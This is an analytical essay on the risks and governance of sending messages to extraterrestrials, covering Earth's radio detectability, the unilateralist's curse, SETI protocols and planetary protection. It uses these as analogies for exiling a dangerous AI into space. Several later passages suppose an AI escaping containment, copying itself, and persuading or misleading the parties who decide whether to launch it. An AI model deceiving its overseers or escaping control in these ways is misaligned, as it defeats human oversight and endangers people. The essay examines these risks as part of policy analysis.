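Vakoch thinks older civilisations may be waiting for newcomers to show that they have "some skin in the game". His answer to the charge of recklessness, in an interview published as Mounk, in *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, comes down to this:

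1. Radio and television signals have been leaking from Earth for about a century.
2. Any civilisation able to harm us across interstellar space must be at least a couple of centuries ahead of us.
3. A civilisation that far ahead can detect the leakage.
4. So anyone who could harm us already knows we are here, and a message only tells them that we want to talk.

Vakoch also blames some of the opposition on cognitive bias. People tend to think that acting is riskier than doing nothing, they remember films about alien invasions, and they care more about losses than about equal gains. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who interviewed him, replies that giving losses more weight may be irrational when $100 is at stake, but that a well-fed person in a strange forest is right not to eat an unknown berry. Vakoch responds that many people are not well fed. When he asked people around the world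 what they would say to another civilisation, one of the most common messages was "Please help." Turchin's case for running an alien program is similar, since a desperate civilisation can have good reason to take a gamble that would be foolish for a secure one.

### The case against

John Billingham, who once led NASA's search for alien signals, and the physicist James Benford want a moratorium. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, argue roughly as follows:

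1. Nobody can show that sending is free of risk, and whoever hears us will probably be much older than we are, with powers we can't predict.
2. Listening has almost no risk and achieves more for the same money.
3. Earth has not yet given itself away, so silence still protects it.
4. So people should stop sending until there is an international consensus.

They support the second premise with cost estimates. A beacon that could be noticed 1,000 light years away would cost about $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it ran continuously. For about $2 billion, astronomers could build an array of radio telescopes to search the whole galaxy for such beacons, and they would not have to wait 2,000 years for a reply. One comparison likens the search so far to examining 1.6 cups of water out of all the world's oceans.

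Hippke and Learned's story of the AI inside a message suggests that listening is not entirely safe either. Billingham and Benford mention dangers of this kind only as science fiction. They also note that SETI guidelines ask for international consultation before anyone replies to a signal, and think it matters even more before anyone sends a first message. (The guidelines now ask for consultation through the United Nations, according to International Business Times UK's *Humanity's Reply Button Locked* (2026).)

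John Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's board, puts more weight on the size of the possible loss. He told Nautilus (*If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering*, 2017) that if aliens are hostile, "their abilities to do us harm can be absolute". He wants governments to ban sending other stars any signal stronger than a television broadcast. The astronomer and novelist David Brin adds that the senders are running an experiment on everyone without asking, and that their beams are millions of times stronger than the radio signals Earth already leaks into space.

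The first premise is too weak to justify a ban on its own, because nobody can show that anything is free of risk. Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, makes a similar point about Stephen Hawking's view that humanity should wait until it is more mature, arguing that people who are not ready for contact should not be listening either. Cortellesi also doubts that aliens would have much reason to attack. A civilisation 1,000 light years away would be acting on news 1,000 years old, and its target might by then be extinct or far better armed. Mounk draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, that a civilisation worried about future rivals might want to destroy them as soon as they invented radio.

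Neither side can show what aliens want. But Vakoch's third premise contradicts Billingham and Benford's, and that disagreement is partly a matter of physics.

### Whether Earth is already detectable

Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, estimate how far away a listener could notice various signals. The distance grows as

*r* ∝ √(*PG* / *Bν*)

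where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* is how tightly the antenna focuses it, *B* is the range of frequencies over which the signal is spread, and *ν* is the frequency. A television picture is spread over so many frequencies that it soon sinks into the noise. But the station also emits a carrier wave, a steady tone with its power packed into about one hertz, which travels much further. The table assumes a listener with a square kilometre of antenna.

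| Signal | Distance at which it can be noticed | Share of the time it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and television pictures | 0.03 light years | All |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 light years | All |
| American missile-warning radar | 60,000 light years | 10% |
| Arecibo radar, pure tone | 200,000 light years | 1% |
| Yevpatoria dish, pure tone | 20,000 light years | 0.1% |
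| Lone Signal, a 2013 messaging project | 1.5 light years | 10% |

Billingham and Benford agree with Haqq-Misra and colleagues on the physics of detecting television signals, but differ over what sort of listener to worry about. Both teams say that a listener 50 light years away would need about a square kilometre of antenna. Billingham and Benford also calculate that even at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, a television carrier wave would be about 70 times too faint for a large existing radio telescope to detect.

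The astronomer Seth Shostak suggested that aliens within a few hundred light years could detect Earth's leakage if they built an antenna as big as Chicago. Billingham and Benford reply that such an antenna would cost $60 trillion, almost the world's annual output at the time. But they seem to have used the area of greater Chicago. An antenna the size of the city itself, about 600 square kilometres, would cost about $1.5 trillion at the same price per square kilometre. That is still expensive, but an older civilisation might be able to afford it.

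Most of the deliberate messages were harder to detect than their fame suggests. Billingham and Benford estimate that listeners with an array about as large as any now planned on Earth could read Cosmic Call 1 only out to 19 light years, but the message's nearest target is 52 light years away. By adding up the signal over four hours, they could detect it out to 648 light years, but they would lose its content. Lone Signal was aimed at a star 17.6 light years away, where a square kilometre of antenna could not have detected it.

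These distances are far below the 20,000 light years in the table for the same Yevpatoria dish, because the table's figure is for a pure tone. Narrowing a signal's bandwidth from 100 hertz to 0.1 hertz makes it detectable about 32 times as far away. Most of the remaining difference comes from Haqq-Misra and colleagues' more generous assumptions about the antennas at both ends. So the best way to announce Earth is with a tone that contains no information, because adding information to a signal makes it harder to detect.

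Brin's "millions" is roughly right for Arecibo, which was about two million times as strong along its beam as Billingham and Benford's figure for television. The Yevpatoria dish is about 200,000 times as strong. Strength along the beam matters less, however, if the signal is spread over many frequencies.

Radars are the best evidence for Vakoch's claim because they reach so far, but each beam covers a tiny spot of sky. Billingham and Benford estimate that Arecibo's beam had a 2% chance of covering one of the 2,000 or so Sun-like stars within 100 light years, and that the radar sent a pure tone for only about an hour a year. They multiply these to get one in half a million. That is the chance that the tone is hitting one of those stars at any given moment, so it is a poor guide to whether the tone has ever hit one. If the hour consisted of 60 one-minute tones in random directions, they would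 hit at least one star in about 70% of years. The true figure is lower because the radar mostly followed asteroids through a narrow band of sky. To detect a tone, an alien astronomer would also have to be looking at Earth during the right minute.

Distance limits who could have heard from Earth, whatever technology they have. The earliest broadcasts have travelled just over 100 light years, and Bentley (2026), in *We may have accidentally sent the strangest messages to 29 alien worlds*, doubts that anyone could decipher them at that distance. One of Drake's optimistic estimates is that the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the nearest about 2,500 light years away. If so, nobody has heard anything from Earth yet. A listener that far away would need about 2,500 square kilometres of antenna to detect a television carrier, but only one square kilometre to detect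 a pure tone from Arecibo.

Vakoch accepts that a strong signal could reveal us to a civilisation 1,000 light years away that would otherwise have missed us. He says he would not aim that far, because he doesn't want to wait 2,000 years for an answer. But a beam carries on past its target star, and anyone further along the same line may pick it up.

Earth can also be detected without radio. Its atmosphere has revealed life for billions of years to anyone with a good enough telescope, and Cortellesi adds that city lights and industrial gases could reveal technology. Hiding from a nearby and much more advanced civilisation is therefore probably hopeless. But the lights and industrial gases are recent, like the broadcasts, and signs of them have not travelled much further. Vakoch is therefore probably right about close neighbours with very large telescopes, but probably wrong about everyone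 else. Billingham and Benford have shown that most past messages did little to reveal Earth, so their moratorium would mainly prevent stronger ones.

### Adding up the benefits and harms

Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the whole dispute into one equation:

*value of sending* = *p*⟨*M*⟩Λ + *benefits at home* − *cost*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the signal. It depends on how much of the galaxy the signal covers, how many civilisations there are, and how many of them have suitable telescopes. People control only the first of these. ⟨*M*⟩ is the average value of contact to humanity, which is positive if contact would do more good than harm. The benefits at home include public interest and practice in writing messages.

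The last term, Λ, is 1 if civilisations survive long enough for contact to matter and 0 if they don't. Haqq-Misra and colleagues set it to 1 if a signal can cross the distance between civilisations once within a civilisation's lifetime, which is a lenient test because a reply has to cross the same distance again. If the galaxy had ten civilisations and each lasted 10,000 years, the nearest would be about 15,000 light years away, so Λ would be 0 and a message could serve only as a time capsule.

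Whether to send a message then depends on ⟨*M*⟩, which nobody can estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contact has a 50% chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 units and a 5% chance of causing a harm of 100. The expected benefit and harm are then equal. Sending is worthwhile if the chance of harm is 4%, but a mistake if it is 6%.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume that ordinary radio is worth far more to people than any risk it creates, so Earth should keep using it. On that assumption, a message that is harder to detect than the radio already leaking from Earth adds no real danger and can go ahead if people enjoy it or learn from it. The sign of ⟨*M*⟩ matters only for stronger messages, and they reach no verdict on those. Lone Signal, whose messages count as harmless by this reasoning, paid for the study and asked for its transmitter to be included. The researchers say the company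 had no influence on their conclusions, and their formula does give roughly the range they report for the transmitter.

### Whether anyone can settle the question in advance

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, argues that we can learn whether contact would be good or bad only by finding aliens. If so, a moratorium on sending messages "until we know more" would last until SETI succeeds, which may never happen.

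Haqq-Misra offers a formal proof based on the halting problem, but it fails because he argues in the wrong direction. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict whether every possible program will eventually stop. To prove that another problem is equally impossible, one has to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra instead shows that the question about aliens can be turned into a question about whether a certain program halts, which is also true of easy questions. For example, anyone can write a program that halts only if 7 is a prime number, and that doesn't make it impossible to find out whether 7 is prime.

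His informal argument is better, because telescopes can't show what aliens intend. But evidence can change estimates of the risk without settling the question. If astronomers found the remains of many civilisations that all ended soon after inventing radio, most people would become less keen to transmit. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggested in 2013 that SETI and better observations of distant planets might help.

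Haqq-Misra describes three policies for deciding whether to send messages without knowing if contact would do good or harm. *Precautionary malevolence* assumes that contact would do net harm, so nobody should send anything until SETI succeeds. *Assumed benevolence* assumes that contact would do net good, so people should send messages whenever the likely benefit justifies the cost. *Preliminary neutrality*, his own proposal, sets ⟨*M*⟩ to zero. Sending is then merely an expense, and anyone willing to pay for it may go ahead until either SETI or METI succeeds. At that point, all sending should stop while the world discusses what to do.

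People who think contact is as likely to be good as bad still have a reason to wait if they might learn more first. Suppose contact is equally likely to have a value of +100 or −100. Sending now has an average value of zero. If people could first learn which it was, they would send only in the good case, and the average would rise to 50. Listening offers a chance to learn more. Zaitsev would object that if everyone waits, there will be no messages to hear, but listeners might still detect radio leakage or waste heat.

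The rule about stopping after the first success also has a flaw. The earliest possible reply from Luyten's Star would arrive in 2042, 25 years after the first message left. If that reply were a threat, any messages people had sent in the meantime would already be on their way.

### Why nobody can take a signal back

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. If the senders transmit a correction ten years later, it will arrive ten years later, wherever the listener is. The signal also continues without any further action from Earth. Sagan died in 1996 and Drake in 2022, but the Arecibo message is still travelling and has covered 52 of its 24,000 light years.

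The consequences of a message could take much longer to arrive than the message itself. The Beatles song will reach Polaris in about 2440, and a radio reply could not arrive before the 2870s. If someone there sent a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, it would reach Earth around the year 6800. The people affected, for better or worse, would have had no part in the decision to send the song and might not know about it.

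### What carries over to exile

Sending a dangerous AI into space raises the same problems as sending messages to other civilisations. A single group can do it, the results may arrive thousands of years later, and a rule to stop if something goes wrong is useless when the news takes decades to come back. But a company that can barely contain its AI might lose everything by waiting, while someone who postpones a message for a century loses little because the stars will still be there.

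The larger difference is in who bears the risk. A message can harm its receivers only if they do something with it, such as running a program hidden inside, and the messages in the table contained pictures, music and text. The main danger is to the planet that sent the message, because it reveals that planet's location. Haqq-Misra and colleagues therefore count only the benefits and harms to humanity. An exiled AI could also endanger Earth, since a civilisation strong enough to defeat it might trace it back to its makers, but it could attack civilisations that had never noticed it coming as well.

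This is why the sum of expected harms for exile includes the receiving parties, whom the equation for METI leaves out. Some of the limits on METI would also not apply to exile. Distance weakens a signal but not an AI that copies itself, and the AI could find a planet whose inhabitants had no telescopes to detect a signal. If humanity died out before anyone replied to a message, contact could no longer harm humanity, but an exiled AI would still be just as dangerous to anyone it met.

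## Who may decide when one sender is enough

A message to another star needs only one willing sender. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, two people wrote the message for Cosmic Call 1, about 20 helped send it, and the project cost roughly $100,000, much of it from small donations. In 1999 Ukraine's space agency halted the transmission after the first of its four stars, partly because press coverage had alarmed officials. Zaitsev went to Kyiv to reassure them, and the sending resumed with no international body involved in the decision.

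Sending an AI away would cost far more, but it too would need only one party with a rocket. When many parties can each do something that affects everyone, it tends to happen too often, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

### Why the most optimistic party decides

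Suppose 20 groups could each launch a dangerous AI, and a launch would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question separately and wants what is best for everyone, but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the launch would help. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them launches is 64%. With 50 groups, it would be 92%.

In the general model, an act has a true value *V*, and each of *N* parties estimates it with a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. A party acts if its estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that a given party takes a harmful act is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for repeated launches.

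The curse is worst for acts that are harmful but not obviously so. If errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each party has a 16% chance of approving the act, and with four parties the chance that at least one approves is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large as a typical error, that chance is only 3% even with 20 parties.

The average of many estimates tends to be accurate, but here the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which becomes more inflated as the number of parties grows. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Australia's rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin decided that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas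 of farmland.

As with repeated launches, the formula assumes that the groups decide independently. If all 20 relied on the same flawed study, the chance of a launch would be 5% instead of 64%. For real groups, it would be somewhere in between.

### Ways to lift the curse

One remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time, though, and they may not know who the others are. Some evidence is also dangerous to share, such as how an AI escaped its last container. Even after seeing the same evidence, the parties may still disagree.

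A group that can't consult anyone can set itself a higher bar by asking what it should conclude if it were the only one in favour. Suppose a launch is as likely to be good as bad, and each group independently judges correctly 95% of the time. A group that favours the launch and knows nothing else should be 95% confident that it is good. If one equally well-informed group disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50%, and if two disagree, to 5%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not apply to every kind of agent, because those who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

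Parties can also keep their own opinions but defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote when they act. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, since one person's errors are no more likely to favour acting than not acting. A vote is better because it also reduces the errors. If there is no time to vote, each party can try to predict the result and act on it.

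The table shows what happens to the 20 groups under different voting rules, if they also have a 5% chance of misjudging a good act:

| Groups that must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 64% | Almost zero |
| Any two | 26% | Almost zero |
| Any three | 7.5% | Almost zero |
| A majority (11) | About 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 90 million |
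| All 20 | Almost zero | 64% |

The figures for a majority are much better than real groups would achieve, because real groups read the same reports and share the same blind spots. But most of the improvement comes from requiring just two other groups to agree. The last row shows the curse in reverse, where any party can block an act and good acts are blocked too often. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that some UN Security Council vetoes are examples of this.

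Deciding who should vote is harder. If only those able to act have a vote, the result is skewed towards acting, because groups that thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. For example, an AI company that refused to build a dangerous system would have no vote on what to do with someone else's. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether everyone affected should have a vote, and whether to exclude a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result, but they leave both questions open.

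### Whether deference would block good acts

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their advice throughout history might not have made the world better, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a rule favouring conformity would hold them back further.

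Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. If people in the past were too obedient, the curse may also have done some good by countering their obedience, but it could still do harm now that scientists win prizes for originality.

The examples are also a poor guide to exile. If hand-washing had not worked, hospitals could have given it up. Petrov acted alone, but to avoid helping to start something nobody could undo. Ellsberg's leak was irreversible, but it risked far less than releasing a superintelligence would.

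*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a better way to tell the cases apart, based on whether later checks can catch an optimist's mistakes. Society often has such checks. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because years of trials will follow. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such checks are missing, which he thinks is likely with rare catastrophes, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups, and exiling an AI also deliberately removes the later checks.

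### What the SETI declarations cover

In the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), SETI researchers agreed not to answer a signal until "appropriate international consultations" had taken place, and left the procedure to a separate agreement. Michaud, a former diplomat who worked on the academy's proposals, explains in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1998) that the signatories are individuals, not governments, and that following the declaration is entirely voluntary. Michaud blames inaccurate press reports for most of the confusion about this.

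The academy then tried to cover first messages as well. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed that the UN General Assembly consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it, and that states refuse to help anyone who ignored the process. The academy's president sent the proposal to the foreign ministers of the countries on the UN's space committee. Some were interested, but none would put it on the agenda, and Michaud's impression was that each wanted another to go first. The academy presented it to the committee in 2000. Nine critics of METI, including Michaud, recall in a letter published as Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) that the UN "noted the report and filed it". They add that SETI researchers could not agree on a rule about first messages either.

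The academy shortened the 1989 declaration in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. The reply clause was the most difficult part. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) describe an October 2024 draft that was stricter than the 2010 version, and a milder alternative from August 2025. By September they had settled on asking researchers to cooperate with consultations through the UN and similar bodies, and to send no reply until the consultations ended.

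That draft, with minor changes, is now the official text. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026) report in *A new version of the SETI protocols* that the academy's SETI committee approved it in a vote between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the board of trustees then adopted it. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 June 2026.

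The academy is a non-governmental organisation, and its declaration offers guidance to SETI researchers. Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, notes that it has no legal standing to forbid anything. A government, a company or a hobbyist with a dish could reply to a signal the same day. Five days after the academy's announcement, an International Business Times UK headline wrongly said that the new protocol "bans" anyone from answering aliens without UN approval.

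A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says the update involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft, but only 30 filled in the main form. Most of those 30 liked the draft, and the committee members who voted approved the final text by a wide margin, but this is agreement within a small profession.

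Under the 2026 declaration, an astronomer who detects a signal from aliens should wait for the world to discuss a reply before sending one. A footnote excludes messages sent before anyone has detected a signal, so until then astronomers may transmit whatever they like. Billingham and Benford had argued that consultation matters more before a detection than after one. Even astronomers who want to consult would have trouble doing so, because the 2026 declaration, like the 1989 one, leaves the procedure to a separate agreement.

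### A world decision, peer review or a conference

Gertz (2016) says in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* that no generally recognised law stops anyone with a transmitter, including Kim Jong Un, from speaking for humanity. He wants national laws and treaties with criminal penalties. He doesn't expect anyone to go to prison, because the directors and staff of large transmitters would refuse to take part in a crime. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule when only a few sites have the equipment, and it would suit rocket launches too.

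The philosopher Kelly Smith argues that scientists have no special authority to decide whether a message should be sent. Even if they could calculate the chance that it would lead to the end of life on Earth, the calculation would not show how large a chance is acceptable. Smith thinks scientists may not choose that risk for everyone, just as doctors may not choose which risks their patients run. He would require something like the informed consent of humanity, though he accepts that nobody could obtain it perfectly. Taken literally, his standard would let any one of eight billion people block a proposal, so almost none would be approved.

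Vakoch thinks the ordinary peer review that observatories already use to allocate telescope time is enough. In *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea*, he tells Nancy Atkinson that it would let scientists judge each project on its merits instead of arguing about METI in general. Gertz calls this woefully inadequate, because the reviewers would probably be a few radio astronomers. He quotes Michaud's view that drawing attention to Earth "is not science, but policy". Peer review also does little about the curse, because a sender turned down by one observatory could apply to another. If five review panels each independently had a 5% chance of approving a harmful message, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 23%. Someone who owned a transmitter could skip the review.

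Steven Dick, a former NASA chief historian, proposed a middle course at a METI International workshop (2017). In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The following February, about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar. Dick thinks they succeeded because they estimated the risk of each type of experiment, rather than judging the whole field at once, and wrote stricter rules for the riskier ones. He suggests that METI researchers could likewise assess each transmission by the strength of its signal, the distance to its target, and whether the planets there are habitable or show signs of life. He considers this more practical than going through the UN, and he would involve people from all sides of the debate and an established body such as the International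 Astronautical Federation.

Dick's plan looks the most workable for radio, because weak signals could go ahead and only strong ones would need wider debate. But Asilomar had the support of the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of American biology, whereas METI projects can run on private donations without such a funder. Exiling a superintelligence would also rank at the top of any risk scale, so it would still need a broad decision under a graded system.

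### One launcher, one hidden copy

Unlike a conference of volunteers, a launch needs a government's authorisation under the Outer Space Treaty. This could remove the unilateralist's curse within a country. The curse would return between countries, as Bostrom and colleagues point out about national laws in general, because the government that thought best of the plan would allow it and everyone else would bear the consequences. If ten governments each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful launch, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 40%.

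The curse also applies to exile in reverse. Exile makes Earth safer only if nobody keeps a copy of the AI, so anyone who has a copy can defeat the plan by keeping it. If 20 groups hold copies and each has a 5% chance of keeping one, perhaps to study it or to defend against a rival's, the chance that at least one copy remains is again 64%. In the invented example from the start, such a copy made the launch worse than doing nothing. A majority vote could stop a launch if governments enforced the result, but it could not make a holdout delete a copy that nobody else knew about. All these figures assume good faith, but a powerful AI would be worth a great deal of money to whoever kept it.

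If the AI itself wanted to leave, it would need to persuade only one of the parties able to launch it. Requiring a majority would make this harder, but less so if the voters all relied on evidence from the AI, because it could mislead them all in the same way.

### Acting alone in an emergency

Michaud noted that nobody needs to answer aliens quickly, since the distances make a few years' delay unimportant. But an AI that was about to escape might leave people only days to decide. If consultation took longer than that, insisting on it could be the worst choice.

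But people can overestimate urgency too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. If several parties face the same danger, the one that overestimates it most is likely to act first.

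Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting a week for a full consultation carries a 10% chance of an escape that would do 100 units of harm, an expected harm of 10. A company believes that launching immediately has a 5% chance of being an equally harmful mistake, an expected harm of 5, so launching looks better. But if the company phoned two equally well-informed rivals and both disagreed, the chance of a mistake would rise from 5% to 95%, by the same reasoning as before. An hour of phone calls would add only about 0.06 units of expected harm if the risk of escape were spread evenly over the week, and very few emergencies are too urgent to allow that hour.

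But the company should not be free to choose whom it asks for agreement. If any of the 20 groups could launch after finding two others that agreed, a harmful launch would have a 7.5% chance of going ahead. If two outside reviewers named in advance both had to approve, and each had a 5% chance of error, the chance would be 0.16%.

An emergency is also a better excuse for some acts than for others. A company that cuts an AI's power without asking anyone can restore it if that turns out to be a mistake. Preparing a rocket takes much longer than flipping a switch. A company that kept one ready for this purpose would have had plenty of time to ask others when it should use it. That leaves few cases in which launching alone could be justified, and the company would need to meet at least these conditions:

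1. Waiting for even the quickest consultation would probably do more harm than a mistaken launch.
2. Shutting down, isolating or destroying the AI has failed or clearly cannot work.
3. The company has good reason to think that most well-informed people outside it would approve.
4. It chooses the option that gives up the least reach, such as an orbit where others could still destroy the spacecraft, instead of a path out of the solar system.

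It should also tell everyone at once, so that others can look for remaining copies and watch for the AI's return. The third condition is the hardest to judge honestly, because a company that had built a dangerous AI would have its own reasons to want it gone before anyone could examine it.

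## Rules against contaminating other worlds

The closest thing to a law on exiling a dangerous AI is planetary protection, a set of rules that diplomats wrote with microbes in mind. The rules cover cargo that can multiply after it arrives and that nobody can retrieve, and space agencies have worked under some version of them since the 1960s.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and to prevent extraterrestrial material from damaging Earth's environment. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen's *Planetary Protection* explains that forward contamination means carrying Earth life to other worlds, and back contamination means bringing alien matter to Earth. The treaty gives no numbers and does not define harm.

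COSPAR, the international committee of space scientists, provides the numerical guidelines. COSPAR (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary, non-binding standard. The policy still has influence because about half the members of the panel that maintains it represent the national authorities responsible for complying with the treaty. In *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*, Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026) call the guidelines "globally supported", though most of these researchers sit on the panel.

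### Five kinds of mission

COSPAR sorts missions by where they go and what they do there.

| Category | Mission | Example | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body that can reveal little about how life began | A landing on Io, a moon of Jupiter | Documentation |
| II | Any mission to a body that could reveal more, but where Earth life has almost no chance of spreading | A Moon landing | Documentation, and for landers a list of certain organic materials |
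| III | A flyby or orbiter at a world where Earth life might spread | The European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter at Mars | A cleanroom, and either a low chance of crashing or a spacecraft as clean as a lander |
| IV | A lander on such a world | The agency's planned Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars | A limit on the microbes aboard |
| V | Any mission that brings material back | Rocks from Mars | Sealed containers and no crash landing (Moon rocks are exempt) |

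Under COSPAR's rules for returning samples, a spacecraft carrying Mars rocks should not be allowed back to Earth or the Moon if the container's seal may have failed and nobody can sterilise the contents. Keeping the spacecraft away makes sense for rocks because they cannot return by themselves, but a dangerous AI might be able to.

A Mars lander that isn't looking for life may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores (the tough, dormant form of some bacteria) on its surfaces, and 500,000 in total. To count them, technicians heat samples to 80°C for 15 minutes and see what grows over the next three days. This count is only a proxy, and the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* warns that growing microbes in a dish can miss as many as 99% of those present. For a lander that is looking for life, the surface limit falls to 30 spores, either on the whole lander or on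 the parts that handle samples. Engineers calculate how many spores should be left from a count taken before the final sterilisation, rather than counting them afterwards.

### Calculating the chance of contamination

To contaminate a planet, a microbe has to get through a series of steps. The National Academies multiply them together:

*P* = *N* × *r* × *s* × *i* × *e* × *g*

*N* is the number of microbes aboard before cleaning, and *r* is the share left afterwards. The other letters are the chances that a microbe survives the journey (*s*), that the spacecraft hits the planet (*i*), that the microbe escapes from the spacecraft (*e*) and that it grows (*g*). Newer calculations treat transport separately, as the chance that wind or shifting ice carries the microbe somewhere it could live.

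Suppose a lander sets off with the full 300,000 spores on its surfaces. Every chance in this table is invented:

| Step | Chance | Average number of microbes left |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, after cleaning | | 300,000 |
| Surviving the journey | 10% | 30,000 |
| Escaping from the spacecraft | 1% | 300 |
| Reaching somewhere warm and damp enough | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Multiplying there | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003 |

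A final number this small is almost the same as the probability that at least one microbe takes hold. Here that probability is 3 in 100,000, below COSPAR's limit of 1 in 10,000. If the chance of multiplying were 1 in 100, the same lander would exceed the limit.

Engineers can measure or model most of the steps, but any estimate of growth is close to guesswork. The last two rows together give 1 in 10 million, the same figure an American report set in 1978 for growth at the Martian polar caps. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967), in *Contamination of Mars*, had defended a figure of 1 in 100 and thought it might be too low. With 300 microbes loose on the surface, their figure makes contamination about 95% likely. The same spacecraft could therefore be nearly certain to contaminate Mars or well within the limit, depending on which estimate was used.

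Estimates of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Academies. In 1984 COSPAR replaced probability with the categories as the basis of its policy.

### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

A COSPAR study group settled on the number, 1 in 10,000, in Florence in May 1964. Eight people took part, and the only Soviet member was ill. According to Sagan, who was a member, and his colleagues, each person present gave a best estimate for every quantity in an equation, and the group arrived at the number after some discussion. They wanted to be 99.9% sure that scientists could finish a long series of experiments on Mars before anyone contaminated it.

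NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave a different account in September 2026, writing that the threshold was "simply based on" what sterilising with dry heat could achieve at the time (*Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, published by Cowing, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since people who know what dry heat can achieve may let that influence their estimates. But Sagan was present, and he was writing only three years later.

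The meaning of the number has also changed. In 1964 it was the chance that a lander carried even one living microbe. Isaacman applies it to the chance of exposing another world to Earth life that could survive and spread there. This is far looser than the original limit, though he calls it a return to that limit. The lander in the table passes his test with 300,000 spores on it but would have failed the 1964 test.

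Even a strict limit for each mission doesn't limit the total risk, which grows with the number of missions. If every mission has a 1 in 10,000 risk of contamination, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one contamination is about 1% over 100 missions and 9.5% over 1,000. COSPAR also has a general limit of 1 in 1,000 for each planet, which ten such missions would use up. In 1969 it gave each spacefaring nation a share of that allowance, which comes closer to limiting the total risk.

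### Protection with an end date

These probabilities cover only a limited time, which COSPAR calls the Period of Biological Exploration. For Mars, it lasts 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft. An orbiter that isn't clean enough to land must have no more than a 1% chance of hitting Mars in its first 20 years and no more than a 5% chance in the following 30. After that there is no limit, so such an orbiter launched in 2026 may crash in 2077 without breaking the rules.

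COSPAR chose a period because it expected scientists to finish looking for life by the end of it. Early planners measured the period in experiments instead of years. One estimate allowed for 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments. According to the National Academies, COSPAR then set the period in 1969 as the 20 years to 1988. Planners later replaced this with a limit that restarts with every launch. Isaacman refers to an "original" 50-year period that is now ending, which doesn't fit that history.

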